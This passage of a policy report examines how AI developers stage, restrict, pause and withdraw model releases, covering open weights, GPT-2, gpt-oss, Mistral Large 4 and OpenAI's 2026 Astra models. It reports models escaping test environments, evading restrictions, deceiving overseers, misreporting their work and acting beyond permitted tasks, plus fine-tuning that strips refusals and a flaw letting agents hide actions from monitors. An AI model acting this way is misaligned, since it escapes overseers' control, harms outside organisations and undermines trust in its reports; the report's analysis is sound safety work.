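Tewari has no data on how much companies learn either way, and says finding out would require following individual projects over time. He adds that a company with many separate pilots may be building useful skills or may be failing to commit, and the number of pilots doesn't indicate which. Klarna's experience partly supports the objection. Its managers acknowledged the loss of quality only after more than a year of large-scale use, and a short pilot might have missed it. But a company that judged its full deployment mainly by cost might have learned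 just as little from a longer pilot.

Commonwealth Bank's experience suggests that a company can test a new system on all the work it is meant to do and still go back more easily if it keeps the old staff until the results are in. The bank cut 45 jobs, but it could see how the bot affected call volumes just by running it on the real enquiries line.

Keeping employees the company may no longer need is expensive, though. Suppose that replacing an employee costs half a year's pay. Keeping one for another month costs a twelfth of a year's pay, so it is worthwhile if there is more than a one-in-six chance that the company will find during that month that it needs them. Keeping them for three months is worthwhile only if the chance over that period is more than one in two. This calculation leaves out the harm to customers while the company is short of staff, which would justify a longer wait. It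 may also be worth keeping a few experienced people longer than the rest, because they could train the replacements.

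## What changes when a release cannot be withdrawn at all?

A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw them, however much it spends. It doesn't know who has downloaded the files or how many copies they have made. By contrast, a company that has dismissed its support staff can hire new people, even if that is expensive.

The people who run a published model can also remove its safeguards. A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, and further training can undo this. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers did this to gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company published in August 2025. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Afterwards, it refused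 almost none of them. This kind of training need not make a model worse at other tasks, such as answering hard science questions.

The milder alternatives to withdrawal disappear too. A provider can block a user, limit the number of requests or filter answers only if the requests pass through its servers. People who have the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they ask. The developer may take a long time to learn of any harm, and even then can't switch the model off. The number of days until the stop, one of the three parts of the cost of a bad release, therefore has no limit, and the harm fades only as people move to other models.

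### What the publisher can still do

The publisher can release a better version. Most users will probably switch, but someone who uses the old version to write malicious software has no reason to, especially if the new one is harder to misuse.

A publisher can also change the licence. The French company Mistral requires a commercial licence from anyone who offers its Large 4 model as a service to others, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Terms like this give a publisher some control over hosting companies, which may serve thousands of users, but very little over a criminal with a private copy. A new licence also normally applies only to new versions.

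Finally, the publisher can help other people defend themselves. When OpenAI published the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 in November 2019, it also released a detector that recognised about 95% of that version's output. On a website with 10,000 posts, 100 of them written by GPT-2, the detector would flag 95 generated posts. If it also flagged 5% of the posts that people wrote, it would flag 495 of those, so about five in six flagged posts would be human. OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%. It also acknowledged that publishing the detector would help people evade it.

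### GPT-2 in four sizes

A developer can stage a release even when every step is irreversible, as long as it still has something to hold back. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says the stages were meant to give people time to study the models, discuss their effects on society and see what each release led to.

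OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It also gave four research institutions access to the larger versions before publishing them.

| Published in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI knew before it published the next version |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | People on forums discussed misuse but showed little technical understanding. By mid-May they discussed it less. |
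| May | 355 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2. Detectors were right about 90–95% of the time. |
| August | 774 million | Readers found the largest version only slightly more convincing. Researchers had trained GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. |
| November | 1.5 billion | This was the last version. |

Releasing a small model without incident is weak evidence about a larger one, because the main worry is what only the larger model can do. The research partners' tests were more informative. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of generated texts out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to publish the largest version.

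Another partner, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, found that extremist groups could train GPT-2 to produce propaganda, and demonstrated this for four ideologies. OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings could change its plan, without saying which findings would, and it published the largest version despite the centre's findings.

By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that monitoring public forums could easily miss governments and sophisticated criminals, the groups most able to misuse the model. They also say that withholding the largest version no longer offered much protection, because motivated people could replicate it from what OpenAI had already published. Other developers had released larger models since August,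 and OpenAI completed its plan partly to give the field an example of a full staged release.

Opinion was divided on OpenAI's original decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reports that academic language researchers were largely negative and that critics saw the secrecy as a bid for publicity. The digital-rights group EFF objected that, whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model, it had hinted at dangers without backing up the claim. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that researchers must consider how people will misuse what they release.

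*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board, not the developer, should choose who gets early access. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access for reporting something unflattering.

### Testing for the worst case

A developer has to be much more certain that a model is harmless before publishing its weights than before hosting it on its own servers. In an example with invented figures, a model brings a benefit of 1 each month for 24 months and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 10 each month. A developer that hosts the model would notice the harm after one month and withdraw the model without further loss, so hosting is worthwhile on average if the chance that the model is harmful is below about 73%. If the developer publishes the weights, the damage continues for all 24 months, so the chance has to be below 10%.

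Suppose the developer puts the chance that the model is harmful at 30%. It should offer the model as a hosted service but not publish it. A test before publication can change this decision. If the test never fails a harmless model and catches at least 74% of harmful ones, a pass lowers the chance to below 10%. A developer that publishes the model has to learn before release what it could have learned in the first month of hosting it. To substitute for rollback, the test also has to cover the changes people might make to the model once they have it.

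Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before OpenAI published it. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least $1 million to spend on computing, who could retrain the model but not build a similar one from scratch. For biology, they trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including finding errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 exercises from hacking competitions.

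OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to the "High" level in OpenAI's risk framework, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The second was whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

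The researchers compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level, and with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four benchmarks and did worse on the others. On tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It was generally the strongest open model, though often by a small margin. In most tests, some other open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did without the extra training or the browser.

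The cybersecurity training made little difference. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3, and none of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, and the company released the model.

The comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not retrain the other open models for harm. They may also have underestimated gpt-oss, since their training data was limited and their tools were fairly simple. They did not add back the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

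Published weights also remain available after the test result is out of date. Someone who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can still use it with training methods and tools invented since then. A developer that repeats such a test each year may discover that an old model has become dangerous, but it can only warn people. This is a reason to require a wide safety margin, but gpt-oss roughly matched o3 in some of the biology tests, and o3 was known only to be below High, not how far below.

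### A preview, then the weights

A developer can also begin with a hosted release and publish the weights later. On 6 October 2026, Mistral opened a preview of Large 4, nicknamed Le Chonk, through its API, where it could still withdraw the model. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that the weights would follow after security tests, and Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions* gave 27 October as their release date.

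Mistral published the weights two days later than that, on 29 October, ending a reversible stage that had lasted 23 days. According to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*, Mistral had improved the model after testing with governments and companies.

During that stage, cybersecurity companies, other trusted partners and state institutions tested a version with fewer restrictions and stronger hacking abilities, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. Testing this version is closer to a worst case than testing the ordinary one, but the testers may not have retrained the model to be harmful, as OpenAI did with its own. It is also unclear which results would have stopped the release. Before the tests were complete, Mistral had promised to publish the weights by the end of the month, which would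 have made it awkward to let the decision depend on the results.

Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyber-attacks, but because the model's weights are open, this figure applies only until someone trains the refusals away. The company acknowledges that the model could make real attacks easier. Its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, also said that the model had tried to escape its test environment. He said Mistral had prevented this, but now that the weights are public, everyone who runs a copy has to contain it themselves.

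The model is too large for a home computer, and all of Mistral's examples use eight graphics processors. Its size limits casual misuse but would not stop a well-funded group.

A hosted preview is reversible only while the weights stay secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), so the company lost the chance to use what it learned from the preview to decide whether to publish them.

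### Does only the added risk count?

People who want stricter evidence for open releases can point to the gap between 73% and 10% in the example above. Their opponents reply that the calculation counts harm that would happen anyway, since withholding a model prevents very little if an attacker can already download a similar one.

Mistral's Large 4 is a good example of how a model that adds little risk overall may still add some for a particular kind of attack. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that the preview scored 38 on a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, while at least five Chinese open models scored between 39 and 46. On the firm's cybersecurity index, Large 4 scored 50, level with one Chinese open model and behind another at 56. But it scored 82% on one of that index's three tests, which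 involves reproducing and then fixing a real software vulnerability. Mistral says this is the highest score of any model.

The argument has to treat benefits the same way. Suppose that 8 of the 10 units of monthly damage in the earlier example would happen anyway, through models that people can already download. Publication then adds only 2 units, and is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 50%. But those models probably provide much of the benefit too. If they provide 80% of it, the new model adds only 0.2 units of benefit a month, and the limit is 10% again. Pointing to similar models therefore helps the case for publication only if the new model adds a larger share of the benefit than of the harm.

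Part of that extra benefit may be protection from losing access. Stock told reporters that once a model is released, "it’s impossible to contain access". That makes misuse hard to stop, but it also means nobody can take the model away from a hospital that depends on it. Mistral argues that losing a model during a cyber-attack can be a security risk. Customers of Claude Fable 5 lost access within hours of the American government's order in June, and a contract guaranteeing access would hardly have helped them. With open weights, they could have kept working if they had suitable computers or a hosting company outside the order's reach.

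Another argument for publication is that closed models stay ahead only briefly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimates that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the open model with the highest score on its index of general capability and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that model. The lag is six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one.

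Epoch AI warns that even this estimate of the lag may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026.

These figures suggest that when a leading laboratory keeps its weights secret, it usually delays the spread of similar general abilities by months, not years. If misuse of its model would cause $1 million of harm a month, publishing the weights today would add about $4 million of harm, or $6–7 million using the longer lag for cybersecurity. This assumes that other developers catch up at the usual pace and that their models are equally easy to misuse. A delay of a few months could still be valuable if defenders use it to repair vulnerable software.

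The estimate does not show that any particular open release is safe or adds no risk. To show that, a developer has to compare its model with other open models on the specific danger, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because two models with the same overall score may differ greatly in biology. The lag also depends partly on the decisions in dispute, since it would grow if developers stopped publishing their strongest models. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level even if each adds little to the one before. They therefore want developers to consider a model's total risk as well as its added risk.

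## How do the leading AI companies stage, restrict and stop releases?

OpenAI calls its usual approach to releases "iterative deployment". It releases gradually more capable systems, watches how people use each one, and applies what it learns to the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts this with the company's caution over GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI then expected AI to leap suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, so it treated weak systems as practice for a dangerous one. It now expects a long series of steadily more useful systems, and argues that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

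This goes further than Gans's argument for learning by releasing. In his model, people who use a system find out whether that same system is harmful. OpenAI also expects to learn about the next system, which works only if the two are similar enough. Years of harmless use of a chatbot that can't break into computers would be weak evidence about one that can. OpenAI partly accepts this, calling lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive. It says that if a model's risks become unacceptable, it may limit the model to trusted users or release only tools the model has developed.

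Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to where this puts the burden of proof. He argued that the company was tipping towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). His objection has force even if rollback is free. In Gans's worked example, releasing to everyone is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below about 39%, but a company that waited for proof of danger would also release at 60% or 90%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thought OpenAI's document was strong given its assumptions, but disagreed with several of them.

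### Restricting functions

OpenAI restricted both who got GPT-6 Astra first and what most users could do with it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its risk framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

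Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the strongest cybersecurity functions, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported. OpenAI planned to extend access to these functions later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems.

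Deliberate misuse, like other rare harm, would probably not show up in a small random first stage. If one user in 100,000 would use the model for a serious attack, a stage with 10,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including one of them. It works better for the company to release the model to everyone without the dangerous function and give that function only to people it has checked.

OpenAI had already set up such checks in February, when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which requires people to verify their identity before they can use more capable models. In April it added tiers, with stronger functions at higher levels of verification, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. OpenAI said the programme was growing from a limited pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Identity checks also let a company withdraw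 a function from one group only, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Fable 5 in June.

Anthropic offers the same model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, as it did with earlier versions. This lets the company change or suspend the public version without taking the other version away from its trusted partners. But the public version still has the dangerous abilities, and only the safeguards keep people from using them. Google also started with restricted access when it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

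Safeguards of this kind rarely stop every attempt. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get around its limits on cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried eight times would have about even odds of succeeding at least once. So it matters that OpenAI also monitors requests and makes the model refuse more often for accounts it considers risky.

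The same checks sometimes stop legitimate work, including work that has nothing to do with cybersecurity. ChatGPT users can review a paused task and let it continue, but a task that runs through the API stops.

A company can also expand a model's powers after releasing it. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's safety documentation about dots, always-on agents that run on the model. An agent of this kind sent about 300 emails during the office move described at the start of this report. The number of Astra's users alone would not have revealed this change.

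OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu customers could use it from the first day. The new version was better at exploiting software flaws, succeeding in 53.5% of attempts in one of OpenAI's tests, up from 31.5%. OpenAI tightened the default limits in response, and acknowledges that the new version is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work. For security researchers, switching therefore meant a partial rollback of the help they needed most, even though the model was better at most tasks.

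### Staff as the first users

An AI company's staff usually use a model before the public does, and they may give it more access than a customer would. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, treats this internal deployment as a separate stage between research and public release. According to a summary by the Chinese technology site ITHome, employees can let a model reach more of the internet, as well as the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, and this access raises the risk.

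OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company paused a small group of staff's access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but it also kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models would have given up. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behavior.

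It then made four changes before it let staff use the model again:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that looks at the whole course of a task instead of one action at a time.
- It gave users a better view of what the model was doing and more control over it.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small number of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which happened to time out before it did any damage. OpenAI says it has seen no serious evasion since it restored limited access, but that covers only several weeks, and no outsider has confirmed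 it.

The company doesn't say how long the pause lasted. It probably caused less disruption than a public withdrawal would have, since no customer had built anything on the model and staff could go back to older ones.

Even so, part of the deployment was irreversible. OpenAI had told the model to post the results of one experiment only on Slack, but the model also posted them on a public website. The company quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the technique. Six later record-breaking entries in a public contest cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak was a useful idea about training small models, but a trade secret would have been just as impossible to recall.

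A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* had taken OpenAI's 2025 policy to mean that the company might knowingly keep using misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions, internally under extra controls. In this case, OpenAI added controls and also retrained the model. It then restored access even though the model still sometimes took unwanted actions in tests, and it relied on monitoring to catch them.

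### Pausing the training

A model can also do harm before deployment, because developers give it tools during training and testing. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's test agents got out of a controlled environment and into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

At the time of the incident, OpenAI protected its public products better than its research. The company says its product safeguards would have prevented the incident, though it bases this on its own later tests. It was not monitoring every training run and test in which models used tools.

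In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused some of its training because of the July incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. Work on customer products continued. The table lists this pause and the other main stops of 2026.

| Company and date | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by July | Staff access to the long-running model | Not published |
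| OpenAI, after the July incident | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic, by 31 August | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently; GPT-6.2 Astra followed 50 days later |

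The companies themselves reported how long their training pauses lasted. Anthropic paused training after it discovered that its models had also reached external organisations during tests.

OpenAI says the new security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gives no total. It estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run it.

The company also shifted the burden of proof to those who want to continue. If the monitoring software reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Brundage had feared the opposite for releases, that someone would have to prove danger in order to stop one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a similar rule for whole training runs, requiring written evidence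 of safety before any run at the frontier continues.

A model's output ends within 35 seconds of staff deciding to stop a research job, according to OpenAI figures in Raj (2026), *Stopped in 35 secs*. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its software finding something worrying, so a stop could take about an hour, of which the switch accounts for only about 1%. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. A quick switch is useful against an agent that fast only if software can also trigger it. OpenAI says its monitoring of Astra in public use can stop suspicious activity automatically.

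OpenAI's September training pause began after a model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed on 1 October.

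ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so safety depends more on the barriers around them.

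In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when Reuters reported this in October.

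### The version that nobody received

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted task without checking back.

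The fault was closely tied to the model's improvement at finishing complex tasks, which Digital Trends described in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its limits. The same difficulty had come up with the long-running model.

Stopping at this point was much less disruptive than a rollback would have been. OpenAI went without an improved flagship for 50 days, but its customers kept GPT-6 Astra and everything else they were using. The company also kept the underlying model to refine for later versions. OpenAI's *Research* page shows that the company released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model with nearly the same abilities, on 29 September, the day after it announced the decision on Astra.

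The decision also counts against the strongest reading of Brundage's criticism, because OpenAI withheld the model without proof that it was an immediate danger. But it is unclear how firm the company's standard is, because it released GPT-6.2 Astra with a related fault. Infobae reports, citing OpenAI's safety documentation, that when the new model describes its work, it more often leaves out the obstacles it met. In early tests, it also resisted attempts to get around its rules less well than GPT-6 Astra did.

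OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses and is investigating the omissions. The omissions may be much milder than the deception in GPT-6.1, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a required score for either model. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes a good test result weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

### Other people's systems

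OpenAI can stop its own agents, but it can't undo what they have already done elsewhere. Reuters reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Even if OpenAI pauses the agents, each organisation still has to find out what they saw or changed. If 100 organisations each spent ten working days on this, the total would be 1,000 days, or about four and a half years of one person's work.

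A company may pause too late partly because it doesn't bear these costs itself. Lawsuits can shift some of them back to the company. In November, California sued OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, and that OpenAI puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

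### Reasons to keep going

When a company restricts a model, it often holds back something it wants to sell. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of AI for defending against cyber-attacks as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. The customers who would pay most for Astra's strongest functions were therefore among those who had to wait for them.

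Investors and rivals add to the pressure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's expected stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A second cancelled release at that moment would probably have been more expensive than the first, though none of this shows that OpenAI released the model too soon. Customers who depend on a model also make it harder to withdraw, as the protests over GPT-4o showed.

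In February 2026, competition led Anthropic to drop a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this exception is that a company that stops alone loses ground to less careful rivals without making the world safer. Leading developers are seldom far ahead of each other, however, so the condition for pausing may rarely be met.

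The strength of the argument for the exception depends on what the pause would prevent. As with open weights, holding a model back prevents little misuse if criminals can use a similar one. But pausing tests stops a company's own test agents from harming outsiders, whatever its rivals do. The training pauses of 2026 mostly served that purpose, so competition is a weaker excuse for not pausing in such cases. Anthropic paused some of its work that summer, although it had given up the general pledge.

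A company would lose less by holding a model back if its rivals agreed to do the same. In September, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called for a slower pace of development. Such an agreement would last only if each company knew whether the others were keeping to it, and most of what outsiders now know about these pauses comes from the companies that made them.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements that let four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, see some of the material its own researchers use, including unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the access falls short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

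Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.
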